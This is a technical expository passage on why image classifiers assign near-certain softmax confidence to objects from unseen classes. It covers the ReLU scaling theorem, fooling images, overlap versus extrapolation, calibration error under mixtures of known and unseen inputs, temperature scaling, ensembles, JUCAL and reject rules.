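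Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three sets of unseen images, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for confidence and over 60% for three other scores based on logits. On average, the classifiers therefore accepted most unseen images at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, but they were not necessarily nearly certain about them. Many ImageNet images get low confidence because they contain several listed objects. The threshold has to be low enough to accept most of these, so an unseen object can also pass with moderate confidence.

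Li and colleagues ran an "oracle" test to measure how much the features of known and unseen images overlap. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart, using labelled examples of both, and tested it on held-out images. On the harder datasets, even this classifier could not separate the two groups cleanly. They treat the shortfall from a perfect AUROC as an error that no feature-based method can avoid. That claim is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier draws a flat boundary and a curved one might separate more of the images. But a real detection method has no labelled examples of the unseen classes, so it usually does worse than the oracle.

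### How often the confidence exceeds 0.9

None of these results shows how often an unseen object gets a confidence close to one. Chen and colleagues give figures from which this can be calculated for near classes. They trained a classification layer on 100 bird species and tested it on 100 others, using features from DINOv2, the general-purpose network that the plankton researchers also used. The classifier accepted a picture as known if its confidence was above a threshold. It accepted 16.3% of all the unseen birds, but 44.2% of the unseen birds given a confidence of at least 0.9.

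The second rate is higher largely because of how it is defined. If the threshold had been 0.9 or lower, the classifier would have accepted every unseen bird with a confidence of at least 0.9, and the rate would have been 100%. The threshold must therefore have been above 0.9, so all the accepted birds belong to the high-confidence group. Dividing 16.3% by 44.2% gives the size of that group, 37% of the unseen birds. The same calculation works for the other two datasets:

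| Unseen images | Accepted, out of all | Accepted, out of those with confidence of at least 0.9 | Share with confidence of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 16.3% | 44.2% | 37% |
| Aircraft variants | 31.1% | 86.9% | 36% |
| ImageNet classes similar to known ones | 21.7% | 76.3% | 28% |

Chen and colleagues also report both rates at a different threshold for each dataset, and the last column is the same to the nearest percent. About a third of near unseen objects thus got a confidence that most people would take as near certainty. The ImageNet figure may be too high because its unseen images come from the contaminated hard split by Vaze and colleagues, where some of the confident labels may be correct.

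The classifier was highly confident more often on known birds than on unseen ones. It accepted 76.2% of the known birds, so at least that share had a confidence above 0.9. The threshold's exact value is not stated, but it was strict enough to reject nearly one known bird in four. At the usual threshold, which rejects one known bird in twenty, the same classifier accepted 82.4% of the unseen birds. The overall rate of 16.3% therefore depends as much on the choice of threshold as on the classifier.

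### Scaling an input

When a classifier extrapolates beyond its training data, it can give near-certain predictions for inputs that resemble no known class. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In such a network, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the confidence as close to one as desired.

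The proof rests on the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it along a straight line away from zero. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the line eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ no longer change. If class $k$ has the largest $v_k \cdot x$, its probability is

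$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} \exp\bigl(-\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + a_j - a_k\bigr)}$$

Every difference $(v_k - v_j)\cdot x$ is positive, so each exponential shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows, and $p_k$ approaches one. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights $v$ in the same region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. "Almost any" excludes the rare inputs for which two classes tie for the largest product.

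The plain aeroplane from earlier, with features of (0, 0.3, 0.2), shows the effect in the toy classifier. Its logits for "truck" and "cat" differ by only 0.1, and "truck" gets a probability of 0.42. Multiplying all its features by 10 would raise that probability to 0.73, and multiplying them by 50 would raise it to 0.993. The aeroplane's resemblance to a truck, measured by the direction of its features, would stay the same.

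Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 doesn't prevent this, because making $\alpha$ 10 times as large cancels the division. A different architecture can prevent it, even with a softmax output. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network's class probabilities approach equality far from the training data. Such a network computes its logits from the input's distances to the training examples, and each example's contribution fades to zero with distance.

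Pixel values have a maximum, so a photograph multiplied by 50 is no longer a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images, but they tested how much the limit helps. They multiplied images of random noise by increasing amounts until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then reduced every value above the maximum to the maximum. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images, depending on the network, still got a confidence above 95%.

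Limits on pixel values therefore don't rule out near certainty. But these images are very unlike photographs of unseen objects. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the colour values reach the maximum, so the picture is mostly white with coloured specks. Hein and colleagues also searched for a factor that gave high confidence on each image, so the test doesn't show how often a camera would produce such an input.

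Their results on ordinary datasets give little sign that confidence rises steadily with distance from the training data. The digit network's average confidence was 0.991 on digits, 0.821 on handwritten letters, 0.654 on clothing, 0.492 on grey photographs and 0.463 on smoothed noise. Among the unfamiliar images, confidence was highest on the letters, which are the ones that share pen strokes with digits. But the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.825 on smoothed noise and 0.764 on photographs from CIFAR-100. Shared features can't easily explain why noise scored higher than photographs of objects.

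### Images built to get high confidence

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made images that people can't recognise but classifiers label with near certainty. They called these "fooling images" and produced most of them by a process modelled on evolution, which alters images at random and keeps a new version if the classifier gives it higher confidence for some class.

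Within 50 rounds, the process produced images that looked like static but that a network trained on handwritten digits classified with 99.99% confidence, for every digit. The process was less successful with AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier that mislabelled 42.6% of test images. After 20,000 rounds of altering individual pixels, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.6%, though the images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. Nguyen and colleagues then used a method that produces regular patterns, with symmetry and repetition, and the median rose to 88.1% after 5,000 rounds.

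The patterned images often contain features of the class that the network returns. One image labelled "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and one labelled "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only has to produce the features that distinguish a class from the others, not the whole object. Similarly, a search for the highest "cat" confidence in the toy classifier would fill an image with pointed ears. With no fur or wheels and an ears value of 3, the confidence would be 0.997. Many of the real images also repeat the same element, and removing the extra copies lowered the confidence slightly. These images therefore result from the same weakness as the finned aeroplane, except that the misleading features were found by a search rather than present by chance.

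A classifier can be highly confident about random noise, even when no one has searched for an input that fools it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples (2014)* uses the term "rubbish class" for inputs that a person would not assign to any of the training categories. One network made errors on 98.35% of such inputs drawn from Gaussian noise, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. A simple linear classifier with a softmax made errors on 59.8%, with an average confidence of 70.8%. The paper attributes these errors to the models' nearly linear behaviour, which makes them more confident as they extrapolate to inputs with larger values. Not every network is this confident on every kind of noise. The digit network of Hein and colleagues averaged only 46.3% confidence on smoothed noise.

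Altering the images can raise that low confidence. Hein and colleagues started from noise images and changed each pixel value by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to maximize the confidence. Each of their four normally trained networks then had an average confidence of 1.000. The AUROC was between 0.000 and 0.035, so the altered noise nearly always got a higher confidence than real images of known classes.

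Such images matter if someone is trying to deceive a classifier. But we can't use them to estimate how often a classifier will be nearly certain about an ordinary object, such as a parrot or a teapot, because the images were produced by searching for high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues' results with AlexNet suggest that near certainty is hard to reach by changing pixels at random, since 20,000 rounds were not enough for most classes.

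### Overlap compared with extrapolation

Pearce and colleagues estimated how much overlap and extrapolation each contribute to the failures of ordinary classifiers. For each of the five 18-layer networks described earlier, they compared an uncertainty score based on the softmax output with a density score, which measures how close an image's features are to the clusters of known features.

If the density score separates known and unfamiliar images better than the softmax score, the features must contain information that the softmax loses. Pearce and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to extrapolation. They attribute any gap between the density score's AUROC and a perfect one to overlap, where unfamiliar images have features inside the known clusters. The table gives the losses in percentage points of AUROC.

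| Network trained on | Loss attributed to extrapolation | Loss attributed to overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Clothing | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 4.2 | 7.4 |

On average, overlap accounts for more of the loss than extrapolation, which Pearce and colleagues believe contradicts a common intuition. The datasets differ greatly, however. Extrapolation accounts for most of the loss on digits and clothing, while overlap accounts for most of it on the three sets of colour photographs. Most image classifiers process images that are closer to the photographs, so overlap probably accounts for more of their loss too.

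Both columns include more than their headings suggest. The extrapolation column includes losses from ambiguous known images, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. These images rightly get low confidence, which makes unfamiliar images harder to pick out. The overlap column includes everything the density score misses, including failures of the density model. Pearce and colleagues worked hard to tune that model but could not rule out such failures.

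The division between overlap and extrapolation also depends on what counts as overlap. This method counts an object under overlap only if it resembles a known class in every feature the network computes, as the fox does. The finned aeroplane shares the feature that separates cats from dogs, but its full feature vector is far from any ordinary cat's. A density score could detect it, so the method would count the aeroplane under extrapolation. The figures may therefore understate how many confident errors occur because an object shares some features with a known class.

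Pearce and colleagues also checked whether rounding affected the results. A computer rounds a confidence extremely close to one to exactly one. With two classes and 32-bit floating-point numbers, a logit gap of 18 is enough to cause this. If a known image and an unseen image both get a confidence of exactly one, no threshold can separate them. Dividing the logits by 10 before applying the softmax breaks such ties, but it made no difference to the AUROC of these five networks.

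These figures measure how well a score ranks images, not how often the confidence exceeds 0.9. Every test set is also an unrelated dataset, so the figures give little information about unseen classes that resemble the known ones, where the scores are likely to overlap more.

### Whether better features remove the overlap

A network that computes more features has more ways to tell an unseen object from a known one. Suppose the toy classifier gains a snout feature, which is 0 for cats and 1 for dogs and foxes. The distance from the fox to the cat grows from 0.2 to 1.0, and the fox is 0.8 from a floppy-eared dog, because neither the cat nor that dog has both pointed ears and a snout. A German shepherd has both, so its feature values still overlap with the fox's.

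The new feature doesn't necessarily lower the confidence. If the snout weights are −1 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", the fox gets 0.60 for "dog". If the first two weights are −2 and 2 instead, it gets 0.92 for "dog", compared with 0.83 for "cat" without the feature. "Dog" is a more sensible label than "cat", but it is still wrong, and the softmax can give it a higher probability even though the features contain evidence that the fox is new.

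Pretraining on a large collection of images is the usual way to obtain better features. Pearce and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on one of five image sets (satellite, cancer, pets, flowers or beans), again using the other four as unfamiliar data. The density score reached an AUROC of at least 0.999 in every case, so overlap could explain almost none of the errors. Confidence alone averaged an AUROC of 0.990. But a network with ImageNet features can easily tell flowers from satellite images, and the experiment included no unseen classes that closely resembled the training classes.

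Li and colleagues ran a harder test on twelve networks of different sizes, with ImageNet-1K as the known data and the 637 hand-picked classes of ImageNet-OOD as the unseen data. The overlap shrank very slowly as the networks grew. Even for the largest, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. The best of six practical methods always did worse than the oracle. Larger networks therefore had features that distinguished most of the unseen images, but methods without examples of those images could not make full use of those features.

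In a wider comparison of 54 networks, the AUROC of confidence generally rose with accuracy on ImageNet. Above about 75% accuracy, it varied more and depended more on the pretraining data. Networks pretrained on the full ImageNet database did much better than others of similar accuracy. But the classes in ImageNet-OOD come from that database, so these networks, like the vision transformer of Vaze and colleagues, had trained on labelled examples of those classes. Their advantage is therefore not evidence about how they handle classes they have never seen.

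Chen and colleagues argue that stronger features can increase the risk of confident errors. On aircraft, they replaced the features of an older network, ResNet50, with those of DINOv2. The share of known aircraft that the classifier both accepted and labelled correctly rose from 10.1% to 49.5%. Among unseen aircraft given a confidence of at least 0.9, the share it accepted rose from 48.4% to 86.9%. This comparison doesn't establish their claim, because the new features changed both the acceptance threshold and the group of aircraft with high confidence. It does show that a classifier can get better at recognising known aircraft without reliably rejecting new ones. The classifier that gave 37% of unseen birds a confidence of at least 0.9 also used DINOv2 features, so large-scale pretraining doesn't by itself prevent near certainty about unseen classes that resemble the known ones.

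## Why good calibration on known classes does not carry over

A user who reads a confidence of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the label is right is relying on the classifier's calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the returned label, $Y$ is the true one and $\hat{P}$ is the confidence. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should then be right. The probability on the left depends on where the inputs come from. A classifier can therefore be well calibrated on photographs of cats, dogs and trucks and badly calibrated once foxes and parrots are among them.

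### Calibration error and temperature scaling

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a researcher sorts the $n$ test predictions into bins by confidence and compares the accuracy of each bin $B_m$ with its mean confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose half the predictions fall in a bin with an accuracy of 0.70 and a mean confidence of 0.80, and the other half in a bin where both are 0.95. The ECE is then 0.05.

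Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were overconfident even on the classes they were trained on. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was typically between 4 and 10 percentage points, and it reached 16.5 for a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. They argue that this happens because a network that already labels nearly every training image correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident.

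Their remedy, temperature scaling, leaves the trained network as it is and divides all its logits by a single temperature $T$. The developer chooses the $T$ that minimizes cross-entropy loss on a validation set of labelled images held back from training. This lowered the ECE of the CIFAR-100 network from 16.5 points to 1.3, and that of a 152-layer ImageNet network from 5.5 to 1.9. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, still describe temperature scaling as the most popular method for calibrating classifiers.

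Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, validation and test images all come from the same distribution. Every image in their tests therefore belonged to a listed class, so an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.3 points measures calibration only on those classes.

### How much the 1/K floor proves

If every input comes from an unseen class, every answer is wrong. The accuracy of each bin is zero, so the ECE equals the mean confidence. The $K$ softmax probabilities add up to one, so the confidence, which is the largest of them, is at least $1/K$. The ECE is therefore also at least $1/K$, and perfect calibration, which would require a confidence of zero, is impossible.

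The proof is sound, but it explains less as the number of labels grows. With two labels, the floor on confidence is 0.5. Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, imagine a cat-and-dog classifier that gives a cactus probabilities of 0.15 and 0.85. More than half of that 0.85 is unavoidable. With 1,000 labels, the floor is 0.001. A classifier that stayed at this floor on every unseen object would have an ECE of 0.1 points on them, much less than the 1.9 points that remained on known classes after temperature scaling. The practical problem is that confidence on unseen objects is usually far above the floor. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, had an average confidence of 0.764 on CIFAR-100 photographs, where the floor is 0.1.

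A classifier can reach the lowest possible confidence by giving every class equal probability on every input, known or unseen. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier which always returns the overall label frequencies is perfectly calibrated on known classes, even though its output doesn't depend on the input. A low expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore useful only together with good accuracy.

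*SmoothOperator* (2026) writes the conditional reading of the softmax as $p(y \mid x, y \in \mathcal{C})$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of known classes. On this reading, learning that the animal is a fox, which is not in $\mathcal{C}$, does not refute a confidence of 0.83 in "cat". But a user deciding whether to act on the label needs the unconditional probability that it is right, and calibration tests the confidence as an estimate of that probability.

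A stricter definition of calibration doesn't help. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) describes calibration of the top label as the weakest kind and contrasts it with calibration of all the class probabilities. When the data include objects that belong to none of the listed classes, the true frequencies of the listed classes add up to less than one. The softmax outputs still add up to one, so they can't all match those frequencies.

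### Mixing known and unseen inputs

Most deployed classifiers receive inputs from both known and unseen classes. Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.8 to 100 inputs from known classes and labels 80 of them correctly. If it also assigns that confidence to 25 inputs from unseen classes, it still has only 80 right answers, now out of 125, so its accuracy at that confidence falls to 0.64.

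More generally, let $u$ be the share of unseen inputs, $a$ the accuracy on known inputs and $c$ the mean confidence on unseen ones. If the classifier is calibrated on known inputs, its mean confidence on them is also $a$. Over the whole mixture,

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-u)\,a, \qquad \text{mean confidence} = (1-u)\,a + u\,c$$

and the gap between the two is $u\,c$. With 90% accuracy on known inputs, 20% unseen inputs and a mean confidence of 0.7 on those, the accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The mean confidence is 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86, which leaves a gap of 0.14. The accuracy on known inputs cancels out, so a more accurate classifier has a smaller gap only if it is also less confident on unseen inputs.

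The same mixing weakens conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The set can't contain the true class of an input from an unseen class, so if 20% of inputs come from unseen classes, the 90% applies only to the other 80%, and the overall frequency falls to 72%. To address this, *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) extends the method and its theory to test inputs from new classes.

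A user usually sees one confidence at a time, so the chance of being right at a particular confidence $p$ matters more than the average. Let $f_K(p)$ be how often known inputs get that confidence and $f_U(p)$ how often unseen ones do. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid p) = p \times \frac{(1-u)\,f_K(p)}{(1-u)\,f_K(p) + u\,f_U(p)}$$

The fraction is the share of inputs with confidence $p$ that belong to known classes. It can't exceed one, so inputs from unseen classes can only make a calibrated classifier overconfident. Calibration errors at different confidence levels therefore never cancel out, and the ECE of the mixture is also exactly $u\,c$.

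Suppose 40% of known inputs get a confidence close to 0.9. The table shows how often labels with that confidence are right for different kinds of unseen classes.

| Share of unseen inputs with a confidence near 0.9 | Chance of being right if 20% of inputs are unseen | If 50% are unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The top row might describe far unseen classes and the bottom row near ones. The classifier reports 0.9 in all six cases. A developer can estimate $f_K$ from a validation set of known classes, but that set contains no information about $u$ or $f_U$, so it would look the same in all six cases. A developer who collected some unseen objects could estimate $f_U$ for them, but other classes may turn up later. The share $u$ can also change between places or seasons. For a plankton classifier, it would change when the bivalves spawn.

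In Chen and colleagues' bird experiment, about 37% of the birds from unseen species got a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with between 76% and 100% of the birds from known species. At these rates, if half the birds in front of a camera were from unseen species, roughly 27% to 33% of the labels at that confidence would be wrong for that reason alone. If a fifth were, the share would be roughly 8% to 11%.

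### Why one temperature cannot repair it

A higher temperature lowers confidence on known objects as well as unseen ones. The table shows the toy classifier's confidence at several temperatures for three objects it labels "cat": an ordinary cat, the fox, and the aeroplane with two pointed fins.

| Temperature | Cat | Fox | Finned aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
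| 4 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

A temperature high enough to bring the confidence for the fox close to 1/3 does the same for the cat. The aeroplane has the highest confidence of the three at every temperature shown. A short feature vector acts like a high temperature, but its length varies between images, while $T$ is the same for all of them.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature raises the entropy of the output for any input, and that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the top label. Keeping the top label is usually an advantage, because calibration then doesn't reduce accuracy, but it also means that the classifier still labels the fox "cat". More general linear adjustments can change the label, but only to another known class.

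Fitting the temperature on a validation set can even move it in the wrong direction. If the classifier labels every validation image correctly, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero and every confidence approaches one. Mattei and Loureiro warn that this can happen when the validation set is too small. They suggest keeping $T$ at or above one so that the fitting cannot make the classifier more confident.

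Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) object in *JUCAL* that standard calibration methods cannot change which inputs rank as more uncertain than others. For methods that divide all logits by a single temperature, this is strictly true only with two classes. With three classes, suppose one input's top logit exceeds the other two by 2 each, and a second input's top logit exceeds the others by 1 and 10. Their confidences are 0.79 and 0.73 at a temperature of 1, but 0.38 and 0.44 at a temperature of 10, so the order reverses. However, fitting the temperature to validation data gives no reason to expect such reversals to favour inputs from known classes over inputs from unseen ones.

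A developer who knew the accuracy on the real mixture could choose the temperature that makes the mean confidence match it. In the earlier example, this would lower the mean confidence from 0.86 to 0.72, perhaps with 0.77 on known inputs and 0.52 on unseen ones. But the classifier would then be underconfident by 0.13 on known inputs and still overconfident by 0.52 on unseen ones.

### Experiments on shifted and unfamiliar data

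Ovadia and colleagues tested whether classifiers stay calibrated when the data changes. They compared temperature scaling with several methods that average over many versions of a network, and ran the tests on images, text and advertising records. They distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. The correct class was still among the classifier's labels, so this part of the experiment concerns covariate shift.

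Temperature scaling gave a low expected calibration error on undistorted and slightly distorted pictures, but the error rose significantly as the distortion increased. It still did much better than no correction on these pictures. On advertising records with some input values scrambled, however, its probabilities had a higher squared error than the uncorrected ones.

For completely unfamiliar data, Ovadia and colleagues reported the distributions of confidence and entropy instead of the ECE, because such inputs have no correct label. This omits little information, since the ECE on unseen classes equals the mean confidence. With networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods gave high confidence on Not-MNIST, a set of pictures of letters. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 processed house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of any method. But a temperature above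 one raises the entropy on every input, so this result isn't evidence that temperature scaling detects unfamiliar pictures.

Their text experiment comes closest to testing unseen classes. They trained networks on ten of the twenty topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and treated the other ten as "shifted" data, though by the definition used here those are unseen classes. Temperature scaling didn't appear to raise uncertainty much on them. Only ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the new topics than on the known ones.

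### Whether ensembles help

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles of ten networks had the lowest ECE on strongly distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. Larger ensembles, of up to 50 networks, did somewhat better, but most of the gain came from the first five. Single networks with twice as many filters did not show the same improvement, so the benefit does not come from size alone.

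How much an ensemble helps on unseen classes depends on how much its networks disagree. The averaged output's confidence can't be higher than the networks' average confidence, and the two are equal only if the networks share a top label. Averaging therefore lowers the confidence on a parrot that the networks label differently, but not on a fox that they all label "cat". If an ensemble lowered the mean confidence on unseen inputs from 0.7 to 0.5 and stayed calibrated on known ones, the gap in the earlier example would shrink from 0.14 to 0.10.

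Averaging an ensemble's predictions can lower confidence on known inputs as well as unfamiliar ones, so the ensemble doesn't necessarily stay calibrated on known inputs. Developers often correct this by applying a temperature to the averaged output. Heiss and colleagues argue that one temperature can't correct aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, and that an ensemble may overstate aleatoric uncertainty while understating epistemic uncertainty. In that case, lowering the temperature makes the ensemble overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and raising it makes the ensemble underconfident on ambiguous known ones.

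Their method, JUCAL, uses two constants. The first, $c_1$, is an ordinary temperature. The second, $c_2$, stretches or shrinks the distance between each network's logits $f_m$ and the ensemble's average logits $\bar{f}$:

$$\bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar{f}(x) + c_2\,\bigl(f_m(x) - \bar{f}(x)\bigr)}{c_1}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of networks. The table shows the effect for two networks that choose between "cat" and "dog". The second column gives how far the "cat" logit exceeds the "dog" logit in each network, and the other columns give the averaged probability of "cat".

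| Object | Logit gaps | No correction | $c_1 = 2$, $c_2 = 1$ | $c_1 = 1$, $c_2 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.1 and 1.9 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Fox | 1.7 and 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Parrot | 3 and −1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A temperature of 2 lowers confidence on the cat far more than on the parrot. Tripling the disagreement between the two networks lowers confidence on the parrot to the minimum without changing it on the cat, but it also doesn't change confidence on the fox, because the networks agree about the fox. JUCAL can therefore correct overconfidence from extrapolation, where networks tend to disagree, but not overconfidence from features that an unseen object shares with a known class.

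On text classification tasks, JUCAL lowered the cross-entropy loss by up to 15% compared with other calibration methods. An ensemble of five networks with JUCAL could outperform an ensemble of up to 50 networks with temperature scaling. Computing the loss requires a correct label for every text, so these gains were measured on known classes. JUCAL chooses both constants using the calibration set, and the value of $c_2$ that suits difficult known inputs may not suit inputs from unseen classes.

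### Adding a probability for "none of these"

*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) calibrates the two kinds of uncertainty by giving them a shared total. It starts from the common rule that rejects an input if a measure of unfamiliarity exceeds a threshold, and otherwise returns the ordinary softmax output. Under this rule, the probability of "none of these" is always zero or one, even for inputs just on either side of the threshold.

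They replace the rule with an additional logit. They fit a temperature on validation images from known classes, calculate each image's unfamiliarity, and relabel the 5% most unfamiliar as "none of these". They then fit a curve that converts unfamiliarity into a logit, choosing it to minimise the cross-entropy loss on the relabelled images. For a new input, the softmax runs over the logits of the known classes and this additional logit. If the fox's unfamiliarity converted to a logit of 3.6, equal to its "cat" logit, the toy classifier would give "cat" and "none of these" 0.45 each and "dog" 0.09.

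Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz tested both approaches on ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the ECE in percentage points, where rejecting an unseen image counts as a correct answer. It includes two measures of unfamiliarity, the largest logit and the Mahalanobis distance.

| Test images | Largest logit, hard rule | Largest logit, joint calibration | Mahalanobis, hard rule | Mahalanobis, joint calibration |
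|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 6.2 | 5.6 | 21.4 | 19.8 |
| NINCO (near) | 40.3 | 37.0 | 18.6 | 17.1 |
| SSB-Hard (near) | 51.8 | 49.4 | 33.1 | 32.2 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 22.6 | 17.3 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Textures (far) | 29.8 | 25.7 | 14.6 | 11.9 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 28.6 | 23.6 | 11.1 | 9.1 |

Joint calibration lowers the error in every row, but the choice of unfamiliarity measure matters more. The Mahalanobis distance more than halves the error on NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues built to exclude objects on the label list. But it more than triples the error on known classes, where the classifier gets 34.1% of images wrong, compared with 25.2% for the largest logit.

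The figures for the hard rule also show how confident an ordinary calibrated softmax is on unseen images. Only the accepted unseen images add to the ECE, each by its confidence. With the largest logit as the rejection score, the classifier accepted 77.2% of the NINCO images, so an ECE of 40.3 points implies a mean confidence of about 0.52 on those. Even if its confidence on the rejected images were zero, the mean over all of NINCO would be 0.40. This classifier had already been temperature-scaled, and its lowest possible confidence with 1,000 labels is 0.001.

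The method has no unseen examples to learn from. Instead, it labels the 5% of known images that look least familiar as "none of these", whatever share $u$ of inputs will be unseen in use. A given picture therefore gets the same additional probability whether $u$ is 1% or 50%, and that probability can't be calibrated in both cases. The relabelled images are exactly those above the unfamiliarity threshold, so a perfectly flexible curve would reproduce the hard rule. The probabilities are softer because the curve's flexibility is limited.

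### Better separation without better calibration

Some newer work tries to prevent overconfidence during training. *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026) attributes overconfidence to the softmax discarding the logits' overall level. The paper instead uses evidential learning, which gives each class nonnegative evidence $e_k$ and a probability of $(e_k + 1) / \sum_j (e_j + 1)$. If three classes have evidence of 8, 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.75. Dividing all the evidence by ten lowers that probability to 0.46. An object with no evidence for any class gets equal probabilities for all of them.

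Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, object that an object from an unseen class can produce as much evidence for a known class it resembles as a real member of that class does. They instead add random noise to a trained network's weights and measure how much the averaged output changes. The values for known and unseen classes also overlapped when the classes were similar, so they added two more classifiers to separate the groups. They report better detection than five earlier methods on three datasets with half the classes held out. But they chose their settings using a validation set that included a fifth of the samples from the unseen classes, which a developer would not normally have.

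*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) states that a well-calibrated model should have low confidence on new classes, and reports that its training method raises AUROC and lowers the false positive rate on them. Both measures depend only on how inputs rank by confidence, so a network with a perfect AUROC could still have an ECE of 97 points on inputs from new classes.

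Better separation makes high confidence more trustworthy. If half the inputs come from unseen classes and the share of those inputs with a confidence near 0.9 falls from 20% to 5%, the chance that a label with that confidence is right rises from 0.60 to 0.80, as in the earlier table. The classifier would still output 0.9, and correcting that number would still require an estimate of $u$.

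## Whether the classifier can be made to reject what it does not know

To reject unfamiliar inputs, a developer needs only a threshold and a score that ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. The score does not have to be a correct probability. How well the best such score works also indicates how much information about novelty a network contains after training only on the listed classes.

### Chow's reject rule

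The engineer C. K. Chow published the standard rule for declining to answer in 1970. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a right one costs nothing and a rejection costs $d$. Returning the top label then has an expected cost of one minus its probability, so the classifier should reject the input if

$$\max_k\, p(y = k \mid x) < 1 - d$$

If a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, the classifier should reject any input whose highest class probability is below 0.8. Chow showed that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate.

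The proof assumes that the classifier has the true class probabilities and that every input belongs to a listed class. If the object may be off the list, the chance that the top label is right has a second factor, and the rule becomes

$$\max_k\, p(y = k \mid x, s) \times p(s \mid x) < 1 - d$$

The softmax estimates only the first factor. The toy classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.83 for the fox, which passes the threshold of 0.8. But if such an animal has only a 0.1 chance of being on the list, "cat" has at most a 0.083 chance of being right. A threshold on confidence can catch some unseen objects if $p(s \mid x)$ tends to be low where confidence is low. Bendale and Boult describe such a threshold as rejecting uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes, and they expect only a small fraction of unknown inputs to get a low probability for every class.

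### What each score measures

Rejection scores differ in the stage of the network they use. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest one in 2016, the maximum softmax probability, which is the confidence itself. The maximum logit and the energy use the numbers from one step earlier:

$$\ell_{\max} = \max_k \ell_k, \qquad E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{\ell_k}$$

A low energy counts as a sign of a known class. The three scores are closely related, because taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

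$$\ln p_{\max} = \ell_{\max} + E(x)$$

The overall level of the logits cancels in this sum, so it affects the other two scores but not confidence. Vaze and colleagues therefore prefer the maximum logit, because unseen objects tend to have short feature vectors and thus small logits. The scores also treat ambiguity differently. A photograph of a cat and a dog with logits of 4, 4 and −3 has a confidence of only 0.50, but its maximum logit is the same as an ordinary cat's and its energy is slightly lower.

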